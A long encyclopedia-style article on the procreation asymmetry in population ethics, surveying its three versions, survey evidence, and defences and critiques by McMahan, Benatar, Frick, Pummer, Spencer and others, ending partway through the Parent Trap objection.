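# The Procreation Asymmetry in Population Ethics

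## The claim, its three versions and how widely it is believed

The procreation asymmetry is a view about the ethics of bringing people into existence. It belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will live and who they will be. To illustrate the view, suppose one couple knows that any child they conceive will live in lasting agony, while another knows that their child would have a long and happy life. Each couple can choose whether to conceive, and nobody else gains or loses either way. Many philosophers think the first couple would do something terrible by conceiving, but the second would do nothing wrong by staying childless.

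A life worth living here means one in which the good outweighs the bad for the person living it, and a life not worth living is one in which the bad outweighs the good. "Happy person" and "miserable person" are shorthand for people with these two kinds of life. The first half of the asymmetry is the claim against creating miserable people, and the second half is the claim that nothing requires or favours creating happy people for their own sake. The asymmetry does not concern the many other reasons a couple can have to want a child.

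### Reasons, permissions and value

Jeff McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the view and stated it in terms of moral reasons. If a person's life would be worse than not living at all, that is a strong moral reason against conceiving him, but if his life would be worth living, that provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" for conceiving him. The words in parentheses allow for what McMahan later called the Weak Asymmetry, on which there is a reason to create happy people, but a weaker one than the reason not to create equally miserable people. Most of the later debate concerns the strict claim, which leaves those words out.

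The permission version concerns which acts are wrong. In *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, Thornley states it as the claim that, other things being equal, it is always wrong to create a person with a bad life and never wrong to decline to create a person with a good one. The value version, which Nils Holtug formulated in 2004, concerns outcomes. On this version, adding a miserable person makes an outcome worse, but adding a happy person does not make it better. This presupposes a ranking of outcomes, which philosophers usually want to be a betterness ordering, in which "at least as good as" is transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

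Someone can accept one of these versions and reject another. Suppose a couple decide against having a third child, who would have been happy and neither a burden nor a gain to them. One may think that the world would have been better with the child in it and that this gave the couple some reason to conceive, but that they did nothing wrong, because people have the final say over their own bodies and families. Anyone who thinks this accepts the permission version and rejects the other two. It is also possible to reject the value version and accept the reasons version. Someone who believes that every moral reason comes from what we owe to particular people can grant that the child would have improved the world and still deny that the couple had any moral reason to conceive, since they owed nothing to a child who never lived.

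Neither half settles whether the second couple *may* have their happy child. Nearly everyone thinks they may, and defenders of the asymmetry usually add this as a companion claim. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, sketches why it is harder to defend than it looks. Even a very good life contains some pain. If the pains count against creating a life and the joys count for nothing, then there is a reason against every birth and, as far as the child's interests go, no reason for it. The usual answer, which Aaron takes from the philosopher Johann Frick, is that the joys can weaken the objection without favouring the birth, much as a patient's consent removes the objection to an incision without being a reason to cut.

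### McMahan's diagnosis

Jan Narveson first discussed the asymmetry in 1967. He was looking for a form of utilitarianism that would avoid two consequences of the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. On that view, it can be better to enlarge a population even if everyone ends up worse off than the original people were, and it is normally wrong to remain childless. Narveson proposed instead a person-affecting view, which judges acts or outcomes only by how they affect particular people. His 1973 slogan was that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The neutral part was later named the intuition of neutrality. In 1981 McMahan reviewed a collection in which Narveson had tried to repair his theory, and argued that the theory contained two different ideas.

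One idea is that being conceived can be neither a benefit nor a harm. To benefit someone is to leave him better off than he would otherwise have been, and a person who is never conceived is not in any condition, good or bad, that could be compared with his life. The second half of the asymmetry follows, because conceiving a happy child does the child no good, so a person-affecting view gives no reason to do it. But conceiving the child in agony then does that child no harm either, so the view no longer supports the first half. One could object to the agony on the ground of impersonal value, which makes an outcome better or worse without being better or worse for anyone, but that means giving up the person-affecting view.

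The other idea is that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some actual person, who can then complain of it. Narveson would have to drop the first idea and allow that a terrible life can be a harm. Both halves of the asymmetry then follow, because a child conceived by the first couple would have a complaint, while nobody would have one if the second couple did not conceive. Philosophers are still developing complaint theories.

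McMahan's counterexample involves a woman with a temporary condition that means any child she conceives now will have a disability, though a life well worth living. If she waits until the condition clears, she will have a healthier child. Most people think she ought to wait. But a child conceived later would be a different child, because it would come from a different egg and sperm. The child she conceives now cannot complain that she should have waited, because it would then never have lived. Since nobody is worse off and nobody has a complaint, the theory implies that she does nothing wrong by conceiving now.

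Philosophers now call this the non-identity problem (McMahan, following Derek Parfit, called it the Identity Problem). It is hard to say what is wrong with creating a less happy person when the only happier person one could have created would have been someone else. The same problem arises for large social policies. Any such policy changes when people meet and conceive, so after several generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it. Even if the policy has left those people with poorer lives, none of them is worse off than they would have been without it.

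Narveson tried to handle the case by adding a rule that whoever decides to have a child should have the happier one. McMahan objects that nothing in the theory supports this rule, since breaking it makes no one worse off than they might have been. The obvious alternative is to drop the requirement that someone have a complaint, and to call an act worse for people whenever another act would have been better for people, including those who would exist only if the other act were done. This gives the right answer about the woman. But if a happy life counts as a benefit to the person who gets it, in proportion to how good it is, the resulting theory agrees with the total view in every case and is therefore incompatible with the second half of the asymmetry.

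One can also attack the first idea directly. McMahan suggested that conception might be a noncomparative benefit or harm, meaning that it is good or bad for the person even though the alternative would not have been worse or better for them. If so, the child in agony has been harmed, and we need not say how well off it would have been if it had never been conceived. But the happy child has also been benefited, so a defender of the Asymmetry still has to explain why the harm gives a reason against conceiving and the benefit gives no reason in favour. McMahan had no such explanation in 1981. In 2009 he still thought the prospects of a compelling defence "not promising", according to Chappell's *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2016).

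### What people say when asked

If theory supports the asymmetry so poorly, its main support must be that it seems true. McMahan wrote that common sense approves of it, and Aaron points out that several defenders take it for granted on that basis and then look for a consistent theory that includes it. Whether common sense does approve of it is an empirical question.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in all. In the one that bears most directly on the value version, they asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and then to rate how the world would change if it contained one more person. The newcomer stood either at +100 on a scale of happiness, the greatest bliss imaginable, or at −100, the worst suffering. Ratings ran from 1 (much worse) to 7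 (much better), with 4 for equally good. A believer in the value version should answer 4 for the blissful newcomer and something lower for the suffering one. A follow-up with 369 people started from an empty world or a world of ten billion neutral people, and showed each participant only one kind of newcomer before asking about a neutral one. These were the average ratings:

| Starting point | Adding a happy person | Adding a miserable person |
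|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Empty world | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

In each row the two averages are about equally far from 4. Caviola and colleagues had expected misery to weigh more, but found no significant difference. The averages do not show how many individuals hold the asymmetry, since a mean of 5.06 is possible even if a fair number of people answered 4. The scale also had no option for people who think the two worlds are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Participants in the follow-up could answer that the question made no sense to them or that they did not know, and under 2 per cent did, but someone can think the worlds incommensurable and still think the question makes sense.

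Other experiments in the series look more favourable to the asymmetry. In one, the researchers asked one group what share of a population must be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence, and another group what share of each person's time must be happy. Happiness was described as like falling in love and unhappiness as like torture. The average answer among the 474 participants was about 75 per cent in both groups. Torture may be more intense than love, so the researchers put the same two questions to another 278 people, this time about mild experiences, and told them that the good and bad ones were exactly equal in intensity. The averages fell to about 62 per cent for populations and 60 per cent for lives, and the most common answer to both questions was 51 per cent. In a further experiment, people cared more about keeping unhappy civilisations small than about making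 happy ones large. Given a choice between one billion and ten billion happy people, they slightly preferred one billion.

In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding (2022) concludes from results like these that people on average endorse significant asymmetries. People do seem to give suffering more weight than happiness, but the 75 per cent figure for populations conflicts with the strict value version, as would even a figure of 95 per cent. On that version, happy people add nothing to the value of a world and miserable people subtract from it, so a world with even one miserable person cannot be better than an empty one, however many happy people it contains.

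All of this concerns which worlds are better. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that someone could rate worlds symmetrically and still think it forbidden to create a miserable person and only optional, though good, to create a happy one. Their pilot studies give a hint of this. One of the researchers, commenting on Vinding's essay, described a pilot in which 101 people rated the creation of a new person by a machine, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). Creating a happy person averaged 4.4, barely above neutral, and creating an unhappy one averaged 1.4. In another pilot, 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need, alongside ten who suffer, before they would push a button to create it. The median ratio was 100 happy people to 1 suffering person. The researcher attributed the lopsided ratings in the first pilot to the machine and the button, and warned against strong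 inferences from any one study of this kind. That explanation may be right, but the ratings may also reflect views about permission, because pushing a button is an act and a question about acts is closer to the permission version than a question about worlds is. Pilots of this size cannot separate the two explanations.

In *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, the economist Dean Spears (2019) had participants read about a happy couple with two children who could not decide whether to have a third. The participants then classified possible facts about the case, such as that the child would be good at sports, as moral reasons for having the child, moral reasons against, or irrelevant. Among 232 people in the first study, 12.5 per cent answered asymmetrically, counting a miserable life as a reason against and a happy life as irrelevant, while 74.1 per cent counted both as reasons. The corresponding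 figures in a second study, with 186 people and a finer scale, were 15.1 and 74.7 per cent. Participants who did well on a short test of tricky arithmetic were more likely to reject the asymmetry, which Spears takes as a sign that reflection weakens belief in it.

Aaron thinks the design cannot support the conclusion. The couple is undecided, presumably because they worry about something, such as illness or the strain on their other children. News that the child will be very happy removes some of those worries, and the only available answer that fits this thought is "reason for". The same goes for someone who agrees with Frick that a child's joys can weaken an objection to having it without counting in favour of having it. A happy child might also delight its siblings. Spears tested a wording on which everyone else would be equally well off either way, and it made no difference, but Aaron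 replies that participants may still have imagined parents who did not know this. Religious reasons for having children could also have influenced the answers.

Aaron also cites figures that Spears passes over. In two other studies, with 239 and 264 people, each participant saw only one quality of life for the child, on a ladder from 0 to 10. The better the life, the more people counted it in favour, but even at the top rung only about 47 per cent did so. The large drop from three quarters suggests that part of the first result came from presenting the happy and miserable lives side by side, which invites matching answers. The other 53 per cent do not necessarily accept the asymmetry, since some may regard the child's prospects as morally irrelevant whether good or bad. In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears adds an argument that no poll could settle, which is that the asymmetry also conflicts with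 several combinations of principles that have robust intuitive support.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, looked for follow-ups to the experiments by Caviola and colleagues and found none. One of his evaluators, Stijn Bruers, suspects that the 75 per cent answers come partly from the wording. If people were asked when a world becomes "overall negative" instead of "overall positive", they might require a clear majority of unhappy people too. The other evaluator doubts that people who have never had to choose between populations have settled views about them.

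Better surveys could show whether philosophers are right to call the asymmetry common sense, but not whether it is true. The same participants' answers give good reason for caution. Many of them preferred a world with a thousand extra people in near-maximal suffering, at −90, to a world without them, because everyone else was at −100 and the additions raised the average. Hardly anyone would want to base a moral theory on that preference. Surveys can still shift the burden of argument, because a philosopher whose only defence of the asymmetry is that everybody finds it obvious relies on that being true.

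### Whether the intuition survives reflection

Aaron ends by asking for thought experiments that isolate the new person's happiness from other factors. Chappell had already proposed one. He grants that the asymmetry looks plausible at first but argues that people have confused it with something else.

Chappell's premise is that it is good that "awesome lives" come to exist, where an awesome life is one of very high quality by whatever standard the reader favours. A world full of such lives seems better than a world without them. Chappell guesses that people deny this because they fear it implies a duty to procreate, and he replies that no such duty follows. We are not obliged to give all we can to the global poor, but we take this to show that morality cannot require so much of us, not that their welfare is worth nothing. Pregnancy is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney, and raising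 a child takes decades. Most people, by contrast, can avoid creating a miserable child without giving up anything they want. This difference in burden would explain why the two couples seem to have such different obligations, even if both possible children matter.

Chappell tests this with a case that removes the burden. A colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant realm that nobody else can ever reach, unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. Chappell finds it clear that you have good reason to leave the apple alone, and plausible that eating it would be wrong. If so, the reasons version is false, and the permission version holds only because of the way human beings happen to reproduce. The case also removes a bias in the usual comparison. People generally accept duties to refrain more easily than duties to act, and creating a happy child requires acting, while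 not creating a miserable one requires only refraining. In Chappell's case, you can let happy people come into existence just by refraining from eating the apple.

Chappell then considers a case that might seem to support the asymmetry. Ann exists, and her life is barely worth living. You can either improve her life greatly or create Ben, whose life would contain as much good as the improvement would give Ann. Chappell agrees that Ann should come first, but thinks this shows at most that Ben counts for less. Ann may have priority because she is badly off. If the existing person already had a splendid life, it would be less clear that she should come before Ben. Alternatively, it may be permissible to favour people who will exist whatever we choose. Neither explanation implies that Ben's happiness is worthless, and Chappell is content to accept the Weak Asymmetry.

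The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* offers answers to all this. One is that creating awesome lives could never justify failing to prevent extremely bad ones. That may be true, but it concerns priorities, and Chappell claims only that there is some reason to create the good lives. A more direct answer is that we cannot really imagine a life without effects on others, and that awesome lives appeal to us because of what such people would do for those around them. The distant realm is cut off from us, which partly answers this worry, but its inhabitants can still affect one another. The reply suggests that the intuition would fade if each of them lived alone in a simulated world. Perhaps it would, but nobody seems to have asked people, and it is hard to remove others from these lives without also removing much of what made them awesome.

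The boldest answer is that the colonists, like everyone, would suffer losses and failures and eventually die, whereas their absence would be a problem for nobody. One could therefore argue that there is a strong reason to eat the apple. This blocks Chappell's conclusion, but the same reasoning applies to any child who would face ordinary griefs, including the second couple's happy child. A defender who uses it will have trouble keeping the companion claim that the couple may have that child.

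## Attempts to explain it from general moral principles

If the couple may have their happy child, the joys of a life must count for something, because otherwise its ordinary griefs would count against every birth. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan (2009) distinguishes two functions that the goods in a life could have. Suppose a possible life would contain 10 units of good and 4 of bad. Goods have a cancelling function if they can offset bads, so that 4 of the 10 units remove the objection raised by the bads. They have a reason-giving function if the remaining 6 units count in favour of creating the person.

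The strict asymmetry requires that the good in a life can offset the bad without giving any reason to create that life. If a life would contain 10 units of good and 4 of bad, the 6 surplus units of good give no reason to create it, and neither would a surplus of 6,000. But if it would contain 4 units of good and 10 of bad, the 6 surplus units of bad would be a reason not to create it.

McMahan calls this combination "strikingly ad hoc". If a treatment would bring an existing patient 10 units of good and 4 of bad, the good would offset the bad and the surplus would be a reason to give the treatment. A defender has to explain why, when the person does not exist yet, the good can still offset the bad but the surplus gives no reason to create them. McMahan knew of nobody who had tried to explain this, and he had no explanation himself.

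### If goods cannot cancel either

It might be more consistent to deny goods both functions when the question is whether to create someone. McMahan finds this view in David Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He thinks this best explains the asymmetry, since uncreated happy people are deprived of nothing. But if pleasures that nobody would miss count for nothing, they cannot offset pains either. The life with 10 units of good and 4 of bad then has 4 units against it and, as far as the child is concerned, nothing in its favour. Every human life contains some bad, so only benefits to other people could justify having a child. Benatar accepts this conclusion, which is known as antinatalism.

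Benatar thinks the reason against creating miserable people rests on the interests of those possible people, not on impersonal value. He points out that when a happy person never comes to exist, we do not regret this for that person's sake. McMahan replies that we cannot feel relief for the sake of a miserable person who never existed either, because there is no one to feel relieved for.

He later added a harder case. You can give birth control to only one of two couples. One couple's child would live for about two years in unremitting pain. The other couple's child would have eighty very good years, but with slightly more total pain scattered through them than in the short life. If the goods in a life cancel none of its pains, you should give the birth control to the second couple and let the first child be born. That is very hard to accept, which is strong evidence that goods must at least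 cancel pains.

### Harming and failing to benefit

Perhaps the asymmetry follows from a principle that most people hold, that harming someone is worse than failing to give an equal benefit. Creating a miserable person would be a noncomparative harm, and not creating a happy person would be a failure to benefit.

If nobody goes without a benefit when the happy person never exists, then nobody is spared a harm when the miserable person never exists either, so McMahan allows both descriptions. However, the principle only makes reasons to benefit people weaker than reasons not to harm them, and most of us think there is some reason to benefit a stranger. Applied to procreation, the principle therefore supports only the Weak Asymmetry, on which the 6 spare units are discounted but still count.

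The discount might also apply when good cancels bad. If each unit of good cancelled only half a unit of bad, 10 units of good would cancel 5 of bad, and it could be wrong to create a life with 10 units of good and 6 of bad even though that life would be worth living. Some philosophers think that people should create a life only if it meets a threshold of this kind.

### The Symmetry Argument

McMahan's argument for a reason to create happy people has six steps:

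1. Creating a miserable person harms him noncomparatively: it is bad for him, although never existing would not have been better for him.
2. There is an impersonal reason to avoid doing what is noncomparatively bad for someone.
3. So there is a reason not to create a miserable person.
4. Creating a happy person benefits him noncomparatively: it is good for him, although never existing would not have been worse for him.
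5. There is an equally strong impersonal reason to do what is noncomparatively good for someone to the same degree.
6. So there is a reason to create a happy person.

He calls the reasons impersonal because, at the time of the choice, there is nobody yet for whose sake one could act. Steps 1 to 3 are a natural explanation of the first half of the asymmetry, and steps 4 to 6 apply the same reasoning to happy lives. A defender of the asymmetry will want to reject step 5, but needs a reason that doesn't also require rejecting step 2.

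In 2009 McMahan thought we had to resist the argument because of its implications. If the reason not to create misery is as strong as the reason not to inflict it on an existing person, then the reason to create happiness should be as strong as the reason to give it to existing people. Death takes away only the rest of a person's life, which usually contains less good than a whole new life would. So creating a happy person could take priority over saving someone's life, and failing to create one could even be worse, in impersonal terms, than killing.

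The distinction between harming and failing to benefit does not help with the rescue case, because letting someone die and declining to create someone are both failures to benefit. Giving extra weight to people who will exist whatever we choose would make the conclusions milder, but creating enough happy people would still matter more than saving a life, which McMahan found very difficult to believe.

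McMahan has since given up the second half of this view, that the goods in a life can only cancel its bads. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013), he considers a choice between creating someone who would live for 80 good years and creating someone else who would live for 60 equally good years. Most people see a reason to choose the longer life. But the goods in each life are already more than enough to cancel its bads, so if goods could only cancel, the extra twenty years would make no difference. He concludes that goods also give reasons.

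A defender can reply that you have a reason to create the longer-lived of two possible people only if you are going to create somebody anyway. McMahan finds this puzzling. If you had no reason to create anybody but decided to do it on a whim, he doesn't see how the whim could give you a reason to create the longer-lived person. He contrasts this with a case of Parfit's in which you can save either one or both of a stranger's arms, at the same great sacrifice to yourself. You may decline, but if you make the sacrifice, you must save both arms. In that case there was a strong reason to save both arms from the start, and the sacrifice merely outweighed it. Defenders of the asymmetry think there is no such initial reason to create someone.

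McMahan also argues from outcomes. The result is equally good whether an 80-year life is created in place of the 60-year life or in place of nobody. If creating the 60-year life instead would be worse than this result, but creating nobody would not be, it seems to follow that creating the 60-year life is worse than creating nobody, which is absurd because that life is good. McMahan grants that the argument may fail if the outcomes are only imprecisely comparable, because then "not worse than" does not imply "at least as good as". He still thinks the burden is on those who say that a benefit matters when the alternative is a smaller benefit but not when the alternative is no benefit.

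The price of his new view is that creating someone who would live for 80 years can be more important than saving someone who would live for only two more, unless the discount on creating people is enormous. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, pays it. He ranks four reasons concerning harms and benefits of equal size, from strongest to weakest:

- the reason not to harm someone who exists independently of the choice
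- the reason not to cause the same harm by creating someone
- the reason to benefit someone who exists independently of the choice
- the reason to confer the same benefit by creating someone

The idea behind the ranking is that missing out on a good matters much more if it is worse for somebody, whereas suffering matters about as much either way.

McMahan admits that this view conflicts with common opinion in several places. Most people think the reason to have a happier child rather than a less happy one is stronger than the reason to have a happy child rather than none, although having a happy child rather than none can add more good. The view may also lead to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls a Sadistic Conclusion. If a life's goods must exceed its bads by some margin before one may create it, then there is a reason against creating any life that is worth living but falls short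 of the margin. With enough such lives, these reasons would together outweigh the reason against creating one miserable person. McMahan thinks there may be ways to avoid this, and the version he preferred in 2013 seems to be one. It discounts goods only as reasons for creating a life and still lets them cancel bads in full, so no happy life has any bads left over.

### Frick's conditional reasons

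McMahan's question about the whim is a problem for any view on which happiness matters only on some condition. Frick defends such a view in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) and in a later version, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Frick thinks that well-being matters because people matter, not the other way round, and that philosophers have gone wrong by treating it as something to promote. If the right response to a good thing is to have as much of it as possible, there is no deep difference between making existing people happier and adding happy people. But we do not treat other values this way. For example, we have reason to treat one another justly, but no reason to create more people so that there can be more just dealings.

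He compares creating a person to making a promise. You should not promise to walk your neighbour's dog tomorrow if you know you will be unable to. But being able to keep the promise is no reason to make it, because you have a reason to keep a promise only if you have made one.

Frick's argument for the second half of the asymmetry starts from a possible person who is not happy because she never exists. Her lack of happiness is a moral concern only if her well-being matters, and her well-being matters only because she does. She matters because of properties she has, such as being able to choose her own ends. In a world where she never exists, she has no properties, so her lack of happiness is not a moral concern. If there had been a reason to create her, failing to act on it would be a moral concern, so there was no such reason.

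This seems to make the first half harder to explain, since a miserable child does not exist yet either. Frick's solution depends on where one puts the word "if". The principle "If I create a person, I have a reason to make her life worth living" gives what philosophers call a narrow-scope reason. It has no bearing on whether to create her, and it cannot be satisfied if she has an incurable and agonising illness. Frick's principle is instead "I have a reason to see to it that (if I create a person, her life is at least worth living)." This reason is wide-scope because it applies to the whole statement in brackets, and one has it before anyone is created.

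From this he derives the first half:

1. I have a reason to see to it that, if I create this child, its life is at least worth living.
2. Nothing I could do would make its life worth living.
3. So the only way to comply is not to create the child.
4. So I have a reason not to create it.

The move to step 4 relies on a rule that Frick adapts from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. Under this rule, if I have a reason to ensure that "if p, then q", and I cannot make q true, then I have a reason not to do p.

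The second half comes from applying the same principle to a happy child. If I create the child and give it a good life, the statement in brackets is true. It is also true if I create nobody, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. Both options comply with the principle, so it gives me no reason to prefer creating the child. Once the child exists, I can no longer comply by creating nobody, so I then have an ordinary reason to make its life worth living.

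Frick needs a further principle for the non-identity problem, which is that someone who is going to create a person has a reason to create the one whose life would go better. He calls this a contrastive reason, meaning a reason to do one thing rather than another that need not be a reason to do it rather than nothing. Promises again provide a model. If I am going to make a promise to one of two people, and could keep it fully to the first but only partly to the second, I should make it to the first. Frick could therefore reply to McMahan that the reason already held between the two possible lives, so the whim does not create it.

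### Objections to Frick

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones. But they argue that it explains the asymmetry only by appealing to a further asymmetry, which it leaves unexplained and which in effect restates the original. They also argue that the wide-scope principle does not help.

*The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (Aaron 2022) gives an example of why the wide-scope form might not help. Suppose I have a reason to make it *false* that (if I create a person, I do not make her happy). An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so I can comply only by creating a person and making her happy. This principle has the same kind of structure as Frick's, but it yields a reason to create happy people, and we cannot choose between the two by logic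 alone.

Frick acknowledges part of this problem. He describes his principle as a standard that one can violate by creating someone but not by creating nobody, and he concedes that such a standard is itself asymmetrical. He says it would beg the question without his separate argument about the person who never exists.

Frick's case therefore rests mostly on that argument, which is open to challenge. The test is whether failing to act on a supposed reason would be regrettable for someone's sake. Failing to create a happy child is not regrettable for anyone's sake, but failing to avoid creating a miserable child is deeply regrettable for that child's sake. Frick can say that he applies the same test in both cases, but it covers only what would be bad about failing to act and leaves out what would be good about acting. An opponent will point out that if the happy child is created, she has moral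 status and her happiness does matter for her sake.

Following a suggestion of McMahan's, Aaron makes a similar point about acting for someone's sake. If this requires only that the person would be affected by being created, then we can create a happy person for their sake, just as we can avoid creating a miserable person for theirs. If it requires that the person already exist, we can do neither.

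*Against Conditional Beneficence* traces the trouble to a confusion between reasons directed at individuals and reasons conditional on their existence. This seems to me to explain why "only people who exist give us reasons" doesn't follow from "people matter". Someone can agree that well-being matters because people matter, and still think we have reason to give a possible child a good life for that child's own sake.

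Aaron also discusses the comparison with promises. In his example, you are going to bring a friend some cookies, and you could either promise to do so beforehand or simply turn up with them. Usually the promise adds nothing of value, while breaking it would be bad. So even someone who thinks we should always promote the good can agree that we have no reason to make promises just to keep them. A happy life is different, because it contains something good for the person who lives it. When a promise does add some good, such as cheering up a friend who is having a terrible morning, there is a reason to make it. Aaron says much the same about desires. There is no point in giving someone an itch so that you can scratch it, but there may well be a reason to awaken a child's desire to learn an instrument.

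Aaron also tests Frick's claim that it is better to meet a standard to a higher degree. In the example, you need to hire one of two freelance designers, both of whom would be adequately paid. One would receive $4,000 after tax and the other $5,000, but both want the same computer, which would cost the first $2,000 and the second $3,000. Each would have $2,000 left, and everything else costs them the same. If higher pay is more adequate pay, Frick's principle favours hiring the second designer. Aaron's informal impression, not based on a survey, is that people think it makes no difference whom you hire. If they are right, the principle seemed plausible because higher pay usually does more good.

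This removes much of the independent support for Frick's principles, though it doesn't prove them false, because someone who believes in promoting the good can explain the same examples. Frick could respond that a happy life adds no value to the world either, and he defends a view of that kind. But then the promise examples no longer support his principles, since whether a happy life adds value is part of the dispute.

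### Reasons that permit without requiring

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) offers a way to make the split between McMahan's two functions look less arbitrary. Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which help make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which help make it permissible without making it obligatory.

The distinction between requiring and permitting reasons also applies outside procreation. Suppose a boulder is about to crush a stranger, and you can stop it only by putting your legs in its path. The stranger's life gives you a requiring reason to do so. The loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to, strong enough that you may decline. But this reason doesn't require you to keep your legs, so you may also save the stranger.

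Now suppose you can press a button that would create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, without affecting anyone else. Her suffering gives you a requiring reason not to create her, because she could complain of it. Her happiness gives you a permitting reason to create her, but not a requiring one, because if you don't press the button, there will be no Amy to complain. You may therefore press it or not. If a person's life would contain only suffering, there would be no happiness to give you a permitting reason, so it would be wrong to create them.

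Permitting reasons play roughly the role that McMahan gave to cancelling. But Pummer also thinks that a permitting reason counts in favour of an act. If so, there is a reason to create Amy, but that reason could never make it wrong not to create her. This view fits the permission version of the asymmetry better than the strict reasons version, which would have to be restated as a claim only about requiring reasons.

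It is still unclear why Amy's happiness should give only a permitting reason, not a requiring one. The boulder case shows that some reasons only permit, but there the permitting reason comes from a cost to you, while the stranger's interest in living gives a requiring reason. Amy's happiness is no gain to you, so in that respect it is more like the stranger's interest. Pummer's explanation is that requiring reasons come from possible complaints and permitting reasons from possible gratitude. In a footnote, Pummer grants that this builds in an asymmetry between complaints and gratitude, but replies that many people find it a compelling way to think about wrongness. It may be compelling, but someone who doubts that happiness and misery differ in this way when we create people has little reason to accept the difference between gratitude and complaint.

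Pummer's solution to the non-identity problem also relies on suffering. On this solution, we can be required to create people who would suffer less in place of others who would suffer more. But McMahan describes a choice between creating one person who would have 80 good years and another who would have 60. If neither life would contain any suffering, neither person could complain of being created, so these two kinds of reason do not require us to choose the longer life.

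## What theories of the asymmetry say in choices with several options

Pummer's button offers only two options, creating Amy or creating nobody, and each of the two couples also has only two. Several theories have acceptable implications in choices this simple, but it is harder to find one that still does when there is a third option. Third options are common, since prospective parents can often give a child a better or worse start in life.

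Philosophers have tested two families of theory on choices with several options. Actualist theories judge an act by how it affects the people who are actual, or who would be actual if the agent did it. Harm-avoidance theories forbid an act only if it harms somebody or gives somebody grounds for complaint. In the standard examples, a number stands for a person's lifetime well-being, positive for a happy life and negative for a miserable one.

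### Counting only actual people

According to moral actualism, an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good for actual people as that of every alternative. Both halves of the asymmetry seem to follow, much as they did from the idea about complaints that McMahan found in Narveson. If you create Adam at −5, creating nobody would have been better for him, but if you do not create Eve at 10, no actual person is worse off. Some philosophers deny that never existing could have been better for Adam. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) point out in *The Parent Trap* that an actualist can avoid this dispute by comparing the total well-being that actual people have under each option.

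But if you do not create Adam, he is not actual, so his misery does not count. The theory then implies that creating him would have been permissible, so creating him is wrong only if you actually do it. A worse problem arises if you must create either Adam at −5 or someone else at −100. Whichever person you create, the theory implies that you acted wrongly and should have created the other, whose misery does not count because it never happened. If you create Adam, for example, you should have created the person at −100 instead.

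In 2007 Caspar Hare described a variant that judges each act by the people who would exist if the agent did it. On this variant, creating Adam is wrong whether or not you do it. But in the choice between −5 and −100, it implies that both acts are wrong, so it doesn't help someone choose between them.

Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* combines the two tests. An option passes if no alternative would be better either for actual people or for the people who would exist if you chose it. If any options pass, those are the permissible ones. Creating Adam always fails, because some alternative would be better for him.

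This theory has the unusual implication that there can be an obligation to create a happy person, but nobody can ever violate it. Suppose Eve would have a good life. If you create her, it would have been wrong not to, because she is now actual and would have missed that life. If you do not create her, you have done nothing wrong. Spencer thinks this fits how the choice looks in hindsight, since people who create a happy person should be glad they did, while people who create nobody have nothing to regret.

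In Eve's case, but not in Adam's, a permission can depend on what you do. Spencer explains the difference by arguing that whatever makes an act permissible must still hold if you do the act, since otherwise you could never use the permission. The same seems true of belief. Your evidence may suggest that you would make a good politician, but if believing this is a sign that you would be a bad one, the evidence does not entitle you to believe it.

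In the choice between −5 and −100, neither option passes, so the theory needs an addition, and Spencer offers two. Hardline actualism implies that nothing is permissible in such cases. Hierarchical actualism requires you to minimise regret, which is the amount by which an option falls short of the best you could have done for the people who would exist if you chose it. Creating Adam has a regret of 5 and creating the other person has a regret of 100, so on this view you should create Adam.

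Spencer also denies that you must create the happier of two possible people. On his theory, whichever you create is the one you were obliged to create. He defends this by dividing the choice into two decisions. If you may decline to create Joy and may create the less happy Lesserjoy, it would be puzzling if you could not do both. The argument assumes that two separately permissible decisions are also permissible together, and that an option stays permissible when other options disappear. Spencer finds both assumptions plausible but not certain, and he grants that one could take the argument as a refutation of the asymmetry.

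### The Parent Trap

Campbell and Kaczmarek's main objection to all these theories concerns Wilma, who has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. Even a miserable child would meet her emotional needs. If she takes a cure before conceiving, her daughter Pebbles will be happy, but the cure is very expensive and will seriously damage Wilma's health.

| Wilma's choice | Wilma | Pebbles |
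|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | does not exist |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only person who counts, and she has 10 when she would have had 12 by having Pebbles without the cure. Moral actualism and Hare's variant therefore both imply that she has acted wrongly. If she has Pebbles without the cure, Pebbles counts too, and their total is 11 when it would have been 12 with the cure, so both theories again imply that she has acted wrongly. She can avoid acting wrongly only by taking the cure and having a child, although this leaves her with 2.

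Spencer's theory gives the same result in more steps. If Wilma stays childless, no option passes both tests, so hardline actualism implies that all three are wrong. Hierarchical actualism compares the options' regrets, which are 2 for staying childless, 1 for having Pebbles without the cure and 0 for taking the cure, so it requires the cure.

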